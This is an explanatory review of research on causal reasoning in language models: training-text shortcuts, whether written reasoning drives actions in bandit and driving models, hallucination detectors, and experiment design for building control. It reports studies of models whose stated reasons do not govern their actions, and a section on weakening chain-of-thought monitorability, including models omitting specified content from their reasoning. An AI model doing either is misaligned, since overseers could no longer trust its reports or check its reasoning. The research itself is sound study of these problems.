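A model might learn to infer causes from word order, since people often mention a cause before its effect. Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, tested this with 100 invented events with names like "event5". They trained Llama 2 models on 36,000 short passages that stated only which events came before others. They then compared the probabilities the models gave to three claims about a pair of events: that the earlier event caused the later one, that the later one caused the earlier, and that neither caused the other.

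The passages came from a hidden set of causal relations, and in every pair tested here the earlier event caused the later one. The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter model chose that claim.

| Wording of the training passages | Test wording: "X causes Y" | Test wording: "Y is caused by X" |
|---|---|---|
| "X preceded Y" | 92.59% | 1.85% |
| "Y followed X" | 0% | 100% |

"X preceded Y" and "Y followed X" mean the same thing, but the model gave opposite answers depending on which one it had read. It had learned the order of the names in the sentence rather than the order of the events in time. This can reverse cause and effect. According to Joshi and colleagues, a model trained on "X happens before Y" almost always predicted "X is caused by Y". Models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters behaved the same way.

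Ordinary text probably teaches a weaker version of this shortcut. Joshi and colleagues searched the Pile, a large public collection of training text, for 40 familiar relations, such as smoking and cancer. When the two terms appeared close together, the cause came first 60.77% of the time. In the experiment, using the other order in 10% of the training sentences made the model rely less on position. The shortcut is therefore more likely to affect a relation that a model has read about only a few times, always in the same order.

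With the word order mixed, the models made another error, the *post hoc* fallacy of inferring that an earlier event caused a later one merely because it came first. When the only options were "X causes Y" and "X does not cause Y", the smallest model chose the causal claim 71.29% of the time, and larger models were more prone to the error. The claim happened to be true of these pairs, but nothing in the training passages justified it.

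### How often a relation and its reverse appear

Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*, searched the training text of two open models, OLMo and BLOOM. OLMo's text contains "smoking causes lung cancer" 13,652 times and "lung cancer causes smoking" 99 times. Across both collections, correct causal statements were on average 12 times as common as incorrect ones.

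The models answered more accurately about relations that appeared more often. For common-sense relations, the rank correlation between frequency and OLMo's accuracy was 0.87, where 1 would mean accuracy always rose with frequency. But relations that people often write about may also be easier to work out, so the correlation doesn't show that repetition made the models more accurate.

Feng and colleagues made up 100 relations between nonsense words, such as "blaonge" and "goloneke". They inserted each relation into ordinary documents 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 times and trained OLMo on them. Its accuracy rose with each increase. They then kept 1,000 correct statements of each relation and added up to 1,000 reversed ones. As they added more, OLMo tended to become less confident in the correct relation, measured by how often it answered yes when asked about it repeatedly. Adding explicit denials had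 a similar effect.

This is good evidence that false statements in training text can weaken a true causal rule. It is weaker evidence that they can replace the rule with its reverse, because Feng and colleagues measured OLMo's confidence only in the correct relation.

### Few texts deny a causal link

People write that heavy rain led to a flood, but they rarely write that it did not lead to a bank robbery on the same day. Gao and colleagues suggest that training text therefore contains many examples of causal links and few of their absence. They offer this as a possible explanation and did not test it by adding denials to the training text. Joshi and colleagues came closer to such a test by adding statements that some events caused others and some did not. The model then became less likely to infer a cause from time order in event pairs that the new statements didn't mention. The result doesn't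 show how much the denials contributed, because they added both kinds of statement.

Later training may also encourage yes answers. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, FLAN-T5-Large, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. They used a public dataset from Anthropic in which preferred answers contained "yes" about twice as often as "no". The model's accuracy on EventStoryLine's non-causal pairs fell from 18.6% to 1.5%.

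OpenAI's models show the opposite pattern. Gao and colleagues describe text-davinci-003 as text-davinci-002 with RLHF added, and it correctly rejected 67.7% of non-causal pairs, compared with 43.1% for text-davinci-002. The effect of RLHF may therefore depend on the feedback data. Three years later, Zhao and colleagues still say the causes of causal hallucination have not been studied enough.

### Do models only repeat causal statements?

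Zečević and colleagues conjecture that when language models answer causal questions correctly, they rely on "correlations of causal facts", meaning patterns in how statements about causes occur together in text. They call models that only repeat such statements "causal parrots".

*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) takes a similar view. It predicts that models will do well with familiar patterns, such as heated ice melting, but often fail with rarer ones, such as spilled coffee damaging a remote control.

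The experiments with OLMo support a modest form of this argument, in which models depend heavily on what they have read and know common relations best. Several results count against the strong form, in which they can do nothing but recite:

- Joshi and colleagues' model had read no causal statements about the invented events. Yet when it read that two events happened in different places, it correctly judged them causally unrelated in 84.5% of cases, against 33.3% for guessing. It may have learned the general principle from text, but it applied the principle to new events.
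- Feng and colleagues asked GPT-4o about causal relations in different circumstances. Rain, for example, may cause flooding where drainage is poor but not where it is good. In one set of questions, GPT-4o said yes 69% of the time without context, 92% with context that strengthened the relation and 27% with context that weakened it.
- By November 2026, the best models had near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3's private games, whose rules they had to discover by playing.

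In the first of these experiments, the same model also read statements that one event would not have happened without another, which is close to a definition of a cause. But it chose the correct causal claim only 28.70% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

The strong form is also hard to reconcile with Zečević and colleagues' own definition. They call a model causal with respect to a question if it can give the right answer about an intervention, whatever the source of that answer. By that standard, a model that correctly recites that air gets colder with altitude is causal with respect to that question. Their claim that language models "cannot be causal" depends on a further idea of understanding, which they associate with learning from physical measurements.

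### From event pairs to control

A model biased toward answering yes might agree both that releasing the fullest lanes helps traffic and that releasing the emptiest lanes does, but the bias wouldn't favor either rule over the other. LLMLight asked the model for the best of four signal phases, which resembles the multiple-choice test where GPT-4 scored 98.1% despite its bias. Causal hallucination could make a model more willing to accept a false rule suggested to it, but it doesn't explain why ChatGPT-3.5 produced the emptiest-lanes rule rather than another.

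The position shortcut doesn't explain this error either, because swapping cause and effect would give something like "congestion makes the light turn green". ChatGPT-3.5 had cause and effect the right way round but was wrong about which choice would help most.

Frequency in training text is a more promising explanation, if the rule came from common advice about checkouts and other queues. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this for ChatGPT-3.5, because its training text is not public. Researchers could test the general idea by adapting the nonsense-word experiment. They could train an open model on documents where "opening the blaonge lowers the water" appears 1,000 times and "opening the blaonge raises the water" appears between 0 and 1,000 times. They could then have it control a simulated tank and see at what ratio of the two sentences, if any, it starts turning the valve the wrong way.

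The bias toward asserting causes is likely to matter more when a controller interprets the results of its own actions. A typical log lists an action and then what happened next, so word order and time order both suggest that the action was the cause. Suppose a model opens valve C, and the water level in a tank then falls because a factory downstream has started its pumps. A model prone to the *post hoc* fallacy would conclude that opening the valve lowered the level, and would open it again the next time the tank is too full. It could discover the mistake by sometimes leaving the valve closed and checking whether the level falls anyway.

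Existing tests of event pairs can't show how often this happens. Zhao and colleagues point out that benchmarks in this field measure whether models can identify or explain causes, and that few studies examine whether that ability leads to better decisions.

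## Bandits and driving: whether the stated rule governs the action

A model that states the right causal rule may still act against it, and a model that states a false one may act well for some other reason. Take the water tank again, with the level too high and valve B letting water in. There are four combinations:

| Stated rule | The action follows the rule | The action goes against the rule |
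|---|---|---|
| **True:** "Opening B raises the level" | The model keeps B shut, and no more water comes in | The model opens B, and the level rises |
| **False:** "Opening B lowers the level" | The model opens B, and the level rises | The model keeps B shut, and no more water comes in |

An engineer who finds a model in the bottom left cell will want to correct its rule. That works only if the model opened the valve because of the rule. Suppose the model tends to open whichever valve the prompt lists first and then writes a reason that fits the choice. After the correction, it correctly writes that opening B raises the level, but it still opens B because the prompt lists it first, and the tank overflows.

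One can test whether the action depends on the rule by changing only the written rule and seeing whether the action changes. Researchers ran a similar test on driving models and found that reversing the stated reason moved the planned path at most a fifth as much as blanking the cameras did. An earlier study of a simple game only compared the model's reasoning with its actions. It found that the model worked out the best move 87% of the time but usually made a different one.

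### Working out the best button and pressing another

The game is a *multi-armed bandit*, named after slot machines. The player has several buttons and 50 presses. Each button gives a random reward around a fixed average that the player doesn't know. The best button so far gives a decent reward, but an untried one might give more, so the player has to balance repeating the best button with trying others.

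Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, told Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, to play by a standard method called Upper Confidence Bound (UCB). In the version the model wrote out, each button gets a score:

score = average reward so far + √(2 × ln(total presses) ÷ presses of this button)

The second term is large for buttons with few presses. An untried button has an infinite score, so a player who follows the method tries every button before repeating any. In the printed example, the model had pressed only two buttons:

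| Button | Presses | Score the model wrote | Score from the rewards it listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 4 | 1.17 | 1.58 |
| Green | 7 | 1.47 | 1.62 |
| All others | 0 | Infinite | Infinite |

The arithmetic error doesn't change the correct choice, since any untried button scores higher than both blue and green. The model wrote that the other buttons had infinite scores and that it would explore them later. But it then wrote that green had the highest score, and pressed green.

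Schmied and colleagues ran 64 games and counted the model's reasoning as correct if it gave the highest score to the right button, which it did 87% of the time. In those cases, they report, the model made the best move 21% of the time and a "greedy" move, the best among buttons already tried, 58% of the time. However, the paper's introduction gives the greedy share as 64%, and an appendix gives the share of correct reasoning as 89%. The 21% and 58% may also be shares of all moves, but even then the model would have made the best move in only about 24% of the cases where its reasoning was correct.

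The result is also narrow, because every press counted as greedy passed over an untried button. If the highest-scoring button was one the model had already tried, pressing it counted as the best move instead. When Schmied and colleagues made the model try each button once at the start, it played almost as well as UCB. So Gemma could use what it had learned about the buttons it had tried, but it didn't explore the others enough on its own.

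UCB is a method for choosing a button, not a claim about what any button does, so this failure is closer to a planning error than to a false rule. In the printed example, the action agrees with the model's last sentence. The mistake comes earlier, when the model goes from the infinite scores to the conclusion that green is highest, and a careful reader could find it.

### What reinforcement learning changed

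Schmied and colleagues then trained two smaller Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. The models wrote their reasoning, chose a button, and received the game's reward. Training narrowed the gap between each model's reward and the reward from always pressing the best button. In games with ten buttons, it also increased the share of buttons the 2-billion-parameter model tried by 12%. A bonus for pressing an untried button raised that share further, from 50% to 70%.

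Schmied and colleagues showed that the smaller models played better after this training. They did not show that it narrowed the gap between knowing and doing, although the paper's summary describes the result that way. They measured the gap only in the 27-billion-parameter model, which they did not train this way, and they did not measure it again after training. The reward depended on the button a model chose, not on whether the choice agreed with its written reasoning, so the smaller models could have played better without acting on their reasoning more often.

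In the same study, all three models tried only about 25% of ten buttons without written reasoning, compared with 40% to 65% when they could write first, so writing affected what they did. Yet a model that learned to copy only UCB's choices did about as well as one that also learned to copy UCB's written calculations, which shows that a model can follow a good rule without stating it.

### Teaching a driving model to give causes

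NVIDIA tried to build a driving model that links its reasoning to its actions. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a system that takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a short explanation, and then plans the car's path for the next six seconds. A typical explanation is that the car should nudge left because a stopped truck blocks the right side of the lane.

It learned from a dataset of explanations called Chain of Causation. Human annotators first watch two seconds of video, usually ending about half a second before the car changes what it is doing, and list whatever might influence the driver. They then watch six more seconds, choose the driver's decision from a fixed list, and write a sentence linking it to causes they have already listed. This order keeps them from citing something that happened later, a fault that NVIDIA's researchers found in earlier datasets. Annotators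 must also prefer the immediate cause, so if a car is waiting third in line at a red light, they cite the stopped car ahead.

The dataset has 700,000 clips. Models such as GPT-5 labelled most of them by a similar procedure, and people labelled roughly a tenth. The causes are still judgements, because nobody can rerun the drive without the truck to see whether the driver would have swerved.

After learning to imitate this data, the model went through reinforcement learning with several rewards. One came from another language model, which graded each explanation against the reference. A second rewarded agreement between explanation and path. A program turned the path into simple manoeuvres, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and compared them with the behaviour described in the text. The reward was 1 if both speed and steering matched, and 0 otherwise. These are the results for a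 small version with 0.5 billion parameters:

| Training | Explanation grade (0–5) | Agreement | Path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for explanations | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Plus rewards for explanations and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Plus all of these and a safety reward | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

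The second row shows why it is risky to judge a controller by its explanations. Rewarding good explanations made them much better by the grader's standard, but the car did what they described less often.

Learning to explain seemed to improve the driving. NVIDIA compared the system with a version trained on the same clips without explanations. In 75 difficult simulated scenes, the share in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, well within the margin of error. The network may have learned more about traffic while learning to describe it, so the comparison doesn't show that a particular explanation determines the car's path. An agreement score of 0.85 doesn't show this either, because a model can raise that score by fitting its words to a path it would have taken anyway.

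### Reversing the stated reason

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the explanations directly. They tested Alpamayo-R1, its successor Alpamayo-1.5, and two other driving models, AutoVLA and ORION. For each scene, they recorded the model's explanation and path, then replaced the explanation and had the model plan again from the same images and motion history. For example, they changed "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side" to an instruction to nudge right because the truck was blocking the left.

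Any change of wording can disturb a model a little, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

effect of an edit = change in path after the edit − change in path after the paraphrase

The table gives the average effect over 349 driving events, as a percentage of the change from blanking the cameras.

| Edit | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
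| Reverse the decision and its reason | 10.1% | 14.9% | 19.5% |
| Negate the decision with a fixed template | 1.4% | 3.1% | 18.3% |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 4.3% | 2.2% | 14.5% |
| Delete the explanation | 25.9% | 6.8% | 0.2% |

AutoVLA responded most when its explanation was removed and much less when the explanation's meaning changed. ORION, tested on different scenes, responded no more to a reversed decision than to a paraphrase. Alpamayo-1.5 responded to meaning, and a wrong explanation could make it deviate from its path. But deleting the explanation had almost no effect, so the model could apparently plan much the same path without one.

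According to Manalu and colleagues, the two Alpamayo models differ only in their final training. The R1 version they tested learned by imitation alone, while 1.5 also went through reinforcement learning. Alpamayo 1.5 responded more consistently to the text's meaning, which suggests that reinforcement learning can make the path depend more on the text.

Blanking the cameras is a drastic change, so a fifth of its effect is not negligible. Reversing Alpamayo-1.5's explanation moved the end of its path by an average of 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did. A larger effect would not necessarily be better. If the model writes that the road is clear but the cameras show a pedestrian, the car should ignore the explanation. A weak dependence on text can therefore make a car safer, but it also makes the text a poor account of why the car acted. Editing the text is then a poor way to correct the car's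 driving.

These edits also changed more than a causal rule. Most of them replaced the decision, "nudge left", along with the reason for it. A stricter test would alter only the rule and let the model draw its own conclusion. In the tank example, one would change "opening B lowers the level" to "opening B raises the level", delete everything after it, and have the model continue. The same kind of edit could show whether ChatGPT-3.5's rule about empty lanes affected the phase it chose.

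### Agreement without dependence

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unedited explanations matched the paths. In 202 scenes from one dataset, AutoVLA's explanation described a move to the left or right, and its path ended on that side in 187 of them. Despite this agreement, the edits suggest that the explanations did not govern the driving. More likely, the same images and route instructions produced both the explanation and the path.

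The Alpamayo models did no better than chance, with the path ending on the stated side in 59 of 121 scenes for R1 and 71 of 155 for 1.5. This is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's agreement score of 0.85, but NVIDIA compared manoeuvres along the whole path, while Manalu and colleagues looked only at which side the path ended on. A car that nudges right around a truck on a road that bends left may well end up to the left of where it started. AutoVLA's leftward and rightward paths ended about seven metres apart, which suggests full turns, and these are much easier to score by endpoint. The chance-level result is therefore weaker evidence against Alpamayo than the edits are.

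In another test, the researchers digitally removed the object that a model had given as the reason for its action. The object no longer appeared in the new explanations, so they did reflect what the cameras showed. But the paths didn't always change to match the explanations. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's explanation changed from nudging right to nudging left while its path stayed about the same.

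*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models causal questions about traffic scenes, such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9% correctly, below the 45.8% expected from guessing. Cosmos-Reason-2, a general model with the same language backbone, got 70.6%. Answers in an unreadable format counted as wrong, which may explain part of the difference. Across the 13 models, accuracy on these questions barely correlated with error in the planned path (−0.1), so a model can evidently drive well by this measure while giving false answers about causes.

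Chembu and colleagues also replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with contradictory instructions, and its path did not change. This test covered a single scene, so the smaller but real effects that Manalu and colleagues found across hundreds of events are a better guide.

Reasoning can also have a more general effect on driving. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) found that when driving models reasoned about what might have happened otherwise, their explanations became more varied and their decisions more cautious. If a model slows down regardless of what it writes, correcting its reasoning won't change its driving much.

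### Hard problems without visible reasoning

Written reasoning should arguably be more trustworthy on difficult tasks. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that a model can do only so much computation before it produces its next word, so a long chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text. Consistent with this, AI Digest's *What's your AI thinking?* describes a 2023 experiment by Lanham and colleagues in which written reasoning matched the answer more faithfully when the model was smaller or the task was harder, apparently because the model then needed the text.

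Newer models have less need for written working. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute on December 2, 2026, reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected. A Chinese news account, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that, without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for the models tested before it was about six minutes.

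In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study from OpenAI, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) link this ability to better text prediction in the first stage of training and to some changes in model design. They expect written reasoning to become a less reliable guide as models improve.

This removes a reason to assume that a model can't ignore its written reasoning, but it doesn't prove that a model does so when it has room to write. That reason was already weak for many control tasks. Choosing one of four signal phases, for example, takes a person a few seconds, far below even the older limit.

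AISI also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. According to 凤凰网, recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they struggled to do it over tens of thousands of words. The test shows what models can do when instructed, and AISI gave no figures for how often they leave content out in ordinary use. Still, the absence of a rule from a model's written reasoning is weak evidence that the model isn't using it.

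A designer can avoid some of this uncertainty by having the written rule control the system directly. In the traffic experiment, for example, GPT-4 wrote a program to run the lights, so an engineer who changed the rule in the code would change what the lights did, regardless of why GPT-4 wrote it.

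## Whether checks for false facts also catch false causal rules

Researchers can catch false facts by looking a claim up, asking the model repeatedly and comparing its answers, or letting it decline to answer when it is unsure. All of these checks can miss a false causal rule. A better check is to try the action the rule describes in a simulator or a safe trial and compare the outcome with that of a different action.

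For example, a language model might control an office's ventilation through a damper, a flap that lets in outdoor air. The office is too warm at 26 °C, so the model writes that opening the damper wider will cool it, and does so. That would work if the outdoor air were cooler than the office, but it is 33 °C outside, so the incoming air warms the room.

### Looking the rule up

In retrieval, a search program finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, so the model doesn't have to rely on memory. Retrieval works well for facts that someone has written down. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies of heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC). One system it describes answers questions about chillers from maintenance manuals. That system produced 31.2% fewer hallucinations than ordinary retrieval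 by sorting the retrieved passages more carefully.

Retrieval could also help with the damper. A handbook might explain that outdoor air cools a building only when it is cooler than the air inside, and a model that read this along with the outdoor temperature could correct its rule. But if an electrician wired the damper's motor backwards, so that the command "open" closes it, no handbook would cover that, and the building's own documents may be out of date. Neubauer and colleagues point out that models of a building's energy use become inaccurate as people replace sensors, renovate, or change control settings without recording it.

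Liu and colleagues argue from their definition of a reference world that retrieval barely helps with the dynamics of an environment. Retrieval changes the view function, but documents contain little about how a particular environment responds to actions, so the model has to infer the rest. Their example of such an inference is whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled. They did not measure retrieval in a control task.

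The argument is weaker when the retrieved material includes recent measurements. In *ThermoLLM* (Bhatt, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a language model controlled a simulated office with five zones. Every 15 minutes, the model received a description of how the sensors and equipment were connected, along with the last ten steps of temperatures, settings and power use. It ranked first for balancing energy and comfort in all six combinations of climate and season. Bhatt and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which a controller did better with only its recent history than with that history plus expert demonstrations.

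A history like this could show that the office warmed after the damper opened, but not whether the damper caused the warming, because the afternoon sun might have warmed the office anyway. If the model opens the damper whenever the office is heating up, its log will have the same flaw as the records of the homeowner who ran the heating only on cold nights.

### Asking again and comparing the answers

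A model that invents a birthday will often invent a different one the next time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a widely used check. They ask the model the same question ten times and group the answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. In the simplest version, the score is

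semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. A high score means that the answers disagree.

| Question | Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| When is this person's birthday? | Ten different dates | −10 × 0.1 × ln 0.1 = ln 10 ≈ 2.30 |
| What does opening the damper do? | Seven "cools the office", three "warms it" | −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.61 |
| What does opening the damper do? | Ten "cools the office" | −1 × ln 1 = 0 |

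The check flags the invented dates but not the false rule that the model repeats ten times. It may also miss the seven-to-three split, because a question with two possible answers can't score above ln 2 ≈ 0.69. A threshold of 1.0, chosen because it works for dates, would never flag the damper question.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790. Given one wrong answer and one right answer, it assigned higher entropy to the wrong one about 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The best other method compared reached 0.698. Farquhar and colleagues designed the check for *confabulations*, which are both wrong and arbitrary, and say that it doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong because of bad training data or a systematic failure of reasoning. A false causal rule that the model has learned is one of these consistent errors.

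Later work shows that consistent errors are common even for ordinary facts. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), about 12% of LLaMA3-8B's hallucinations on a set of general-knowledge questions were identical in all ten attempts. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated errors that stayed the same across 15 further samples from errors that varied. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on the consistent ones, which is no better than guessing. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but about as many consistent ones. This suggests that semantic entropy catches a smaller share of errors as models improve, although Tan and colleagues tested models from 2024 and the pattern may not hold for today's best models.

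Semantic entropy also does worse on some other tests. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.595 for semantic entropy on a different benchmark, and 0.825 for a detector that combines it with 30 other signals.

An engineer who uses repeated sampling should check whether the answers agree on the causal rule as well as the action. Ten answers might all recommend opening the damper, five because outdoor air is cool and five because the room needs fresh air. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes a version of repeated sampling that takes one claim from an answer, generates 25 new answers to the same prompt, and records whether each one supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. If the claim is the reason for the action, this could reveal disagreement about the reason even when every answer recommends the same action.

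A second model can catch some consistent errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions to which Qwen2.5-14B kept giving the same wrong answer. Tan and colleagues therefore built a detector that also uses a second model's internal activity as it processes the first model's answer. This addition raised the AUROC for detecting Llama3.1-8B's consistent errors on science questions from 0.79 to 0.87.

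A second model would help catch the false rule about the damper if that rule were specific to the first model. It would help less with the false rule that a higher thermostat setting heats a room faster, because both models could have learned it from the same kind of text. The same limit applies to a language model acting as critic, as in HeraldLight.

### Facts that appear once in training

Another approach is to have the model judge how likely it is to be right and decline to answer when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues give a mathematical reason why models need this option. They show that a calibrated model that has finished only its first stage of training will get some facts wrong, even if its training text contains no errors.

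The proof concerns arbitrary facts, where each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others. Birthdays are close to this. The *singleton rate*, sr, is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays, E is 364. If a calibrated model trains on 100 million examples and 20% are singletons, its error rate is at least 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 18%.

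Singletons matter because Alan Turing's estimate implies that if many items in a sample appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. According to *Innovation* (2026), a later paper on this theory, if the theory's assumptions hold, a calibrated model hallucinates at roughly the rate at which it would encounter facts missing from its training data.

The bound doesn't apply to most causal rules, because they aren't independent of one another. Outdoor air affects one office much as it affects the next, so a model can be right about a building that its training text never mentions. Whether a damper motor is wired in reverse is more like a birthday, because it can't be inferred from other buildings. But that question has only one wrong answer, so E is 1, the term 2/E is 2, and the bound is negative and therefore useless.

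Kalai and colleagues have another result that fits rules better. For multiple-choice questions with C options and one correct answer,

error rate ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt

where opt is the lowest error rate that any model of a given type could achieve in telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Their example is an old kind of language model that sees only the previous two words. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man with "his mind". In both cases it sees only "out of". The correct answers are therefore indistinguishable to it, opt is 1/2, and it must be wrong at least half the time.

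The office controller would have the same problem if it didn't know the outdoor temperature. Suppose half the days are hot and half are cool. Opening the damper warms the office on hot days and cools it on cool days, so a controller that can't tell the days apart will be wrong about the damper's effect half the time, however well it reasons, and needs an outdoor sensor to do better.

Kalai and colleagues list two more sources of error that apply to rules. A model can repeat false statements from its training text, such as the popular belief about thermostats, and it can make mistakes on questions unlike any it trained on. Neither source depends on the share of facts that appear only once in the training text.

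### Rewarding a model for declining

Later training could teach models to admit uncertainty, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage it. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model a confidence target t and scoring a correct answer 1, declining 0, and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). A model that has a chance p of being right then expects to score

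p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

if it answers. This is positive only when p is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model that is 80% sure would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 and should decline, while one that is 95% sure would expect 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 and should answer.

Kalai and colleagues think the ideal penalty might reflect real harm, but that this is impractical for general tests because the harm varies with the task. It's easier in a single building, where an engineer can estimate the harm from an hour of overheating and set the target accordingly. A model unsure about the wiring could then ask someone to check it before moving the damper.

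Letting a model abstain when its confidence is low does little to stop it from applying a false rule to which it assigns high confidence. Even if the model is perfectly calibrated, about five of every 100 rules to which it assigns 95% confidence are false. A controller that acts every 15 minutes can apply a false rule 96 times a day, whereas an invented birthday makes one answer wrong.

### Trying both actions

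A causal rule predicts what will happen after an action, so the natural check is to act. For two actions a and b and an outcome Y, the quantity to estimate is

effect = E[Y | do(a)] − E[Y | do(b)]

where E is the average. The estimate is the average outcome over trials with a, minus the average over trials with b. Its standard error, which indicates how far chance is likely to move it, is

standard error = √(s²ₐ/nₐ + s²ᵦ/nᵦ)

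where s is the standard deviation of the outcomes under each action (their typical distance from the average), and n is the number of trials.

To test the damper rule, an engineer could choose 20 hot afternoons and draw lots to decide which ten have the damper wide open and which ten have it at its minimum. The outcome is the change in the office's temperature over the next hour. The engineer then does the same on 20 cool afternoons. With invented numbers, the results might be:

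| Weather | Wide open: average change (standard deviation) | Minimum: average change (standard deviation) | Estimated effect of opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | +0.8 °C (0.5) | −0.1 °C (0.4) | +0.9 °C |
| Cool | −1.1 °C (0.5) | −0.2 °C (0.4) | −0.9 °C |

In both rows the standard error is √(0.25/10 + 0.16/10) ≈ 0.20 degrees. With ten trials of each action, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.1 standard errors, or 0.43 degrees, on either side of the estimate. In hot weather, the interval for the effect of opening the damper is therefore about +0.5 to +1.3 degrees. The whole interval is above zero, so there is strong evidence that the model's rule is false on hot afternoons.

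Drawing lots prevents the weather or the model's own habits from affecting which afternoons get an open damper. The trial also tests what the command does in this building. If the motor ran backwards, the results would be reversed, even if nobody had thought to check the wiring.

Halving the uncertainty interval takes four times as many trials, or 40 afternoons for each setting. This is one reason to use a simulator. A real office can have only one damper setting at a time, but a simulator can run the same afternoon twice, with the same sun and the same people in the office, and change only the damper. If the simulator has no randomness, one pair of runs gives the exact difference for the simulated building.

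Disproving the rule may not change the controller's behaviour. Editing the written reasoning of driving models often had little effect on their paths, so after correcting the rule, the engineer should check that the model now keeps the damper closed in hot weather.

### When a trial gives the wrong answer

An engineer who ignored the weather and pooled all 40 afternoons would find the same average change, −0.15 degrees, with the damper wide open and with it at its minimum, so the estimated effect would be exactly zero. The engineer might conclude that the damper does nothing, although it has a large effect in both kinds of weather. Trials run only in spring would have supported the model's rule, and the mistake would have appeared in July.

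A trial can also mislead if it ends before delayed effects appear. Suppose a controller cools an office hard at six in the morning so that the walls stay cool all day. This uses 10 extra kilowatt-hours in the first hour and saves 14 in the afternoon. An engineer who ends the trial after an hour would measure only the extra 10 and conclude that early cooling wastes energy, when it saves 4 over the day. Cool walls can also affect the next trial, so the engineer has to wait for the building to recover or account for the earlier settings. ThermoLLM's history covers ten steps of 15 minutes, so by the afternoon it would no longer include the action taken at six.

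A simulator can also be wrong. Language models now help write building simulations, and Neubauer and colleagues warn that the results can be "executable but wrong". One system they review produced files that ran every time and cut an expert's work from four hours to nine minutes. But a file can run with the wrong floor area, schedule or connections between machines. If a language model that uses the false rule that outdoor air always cools a room also writes the simulator, it could build the same rule into the program, and the rule would then pass the test.

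Some simulator errors do not affect the comparison. If the simulator makes the office one degree too warm under both settings, the error cancels out when the engineer subtracts one result from the other. An error in how much air the damper lets in remains in the difference, so matching the simulator to past temperatures is not enough if the damper hardly moved during that time. A few real trials with the damper in different positions would show whether the simulator responds correctly.

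### Testing causal links in buildings

*GRID* (Ehsan, Xia and Ortiz, 2025) looks for causal links in data from buildings and tests them by intervention. Two statistical methods and GPT-3.5 each propose links, such as one from temperature to energy use. GRID first tests the links that the fewest methods proposed. GPT-3.5 turns each test into a command, for example to switch on a heater, and the system measures the change in the supposed effect. It then adds the new data with extra weight and searches for links again.

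The table gives F1 scores for the links found, calculated in the same way as the link score for cloud outages. A perfect score is 1. The middle column combines the three methods without any interventions.

| Setting | Language model alone | Combined, no interventions | Full GRID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated room | 0.36 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Simulated room with noisy sensors | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Simulated room with hidden influences | 0.36 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
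| Records from over 1,400 buildings | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Real office testbed | 0.86 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Large simulation with five zones | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

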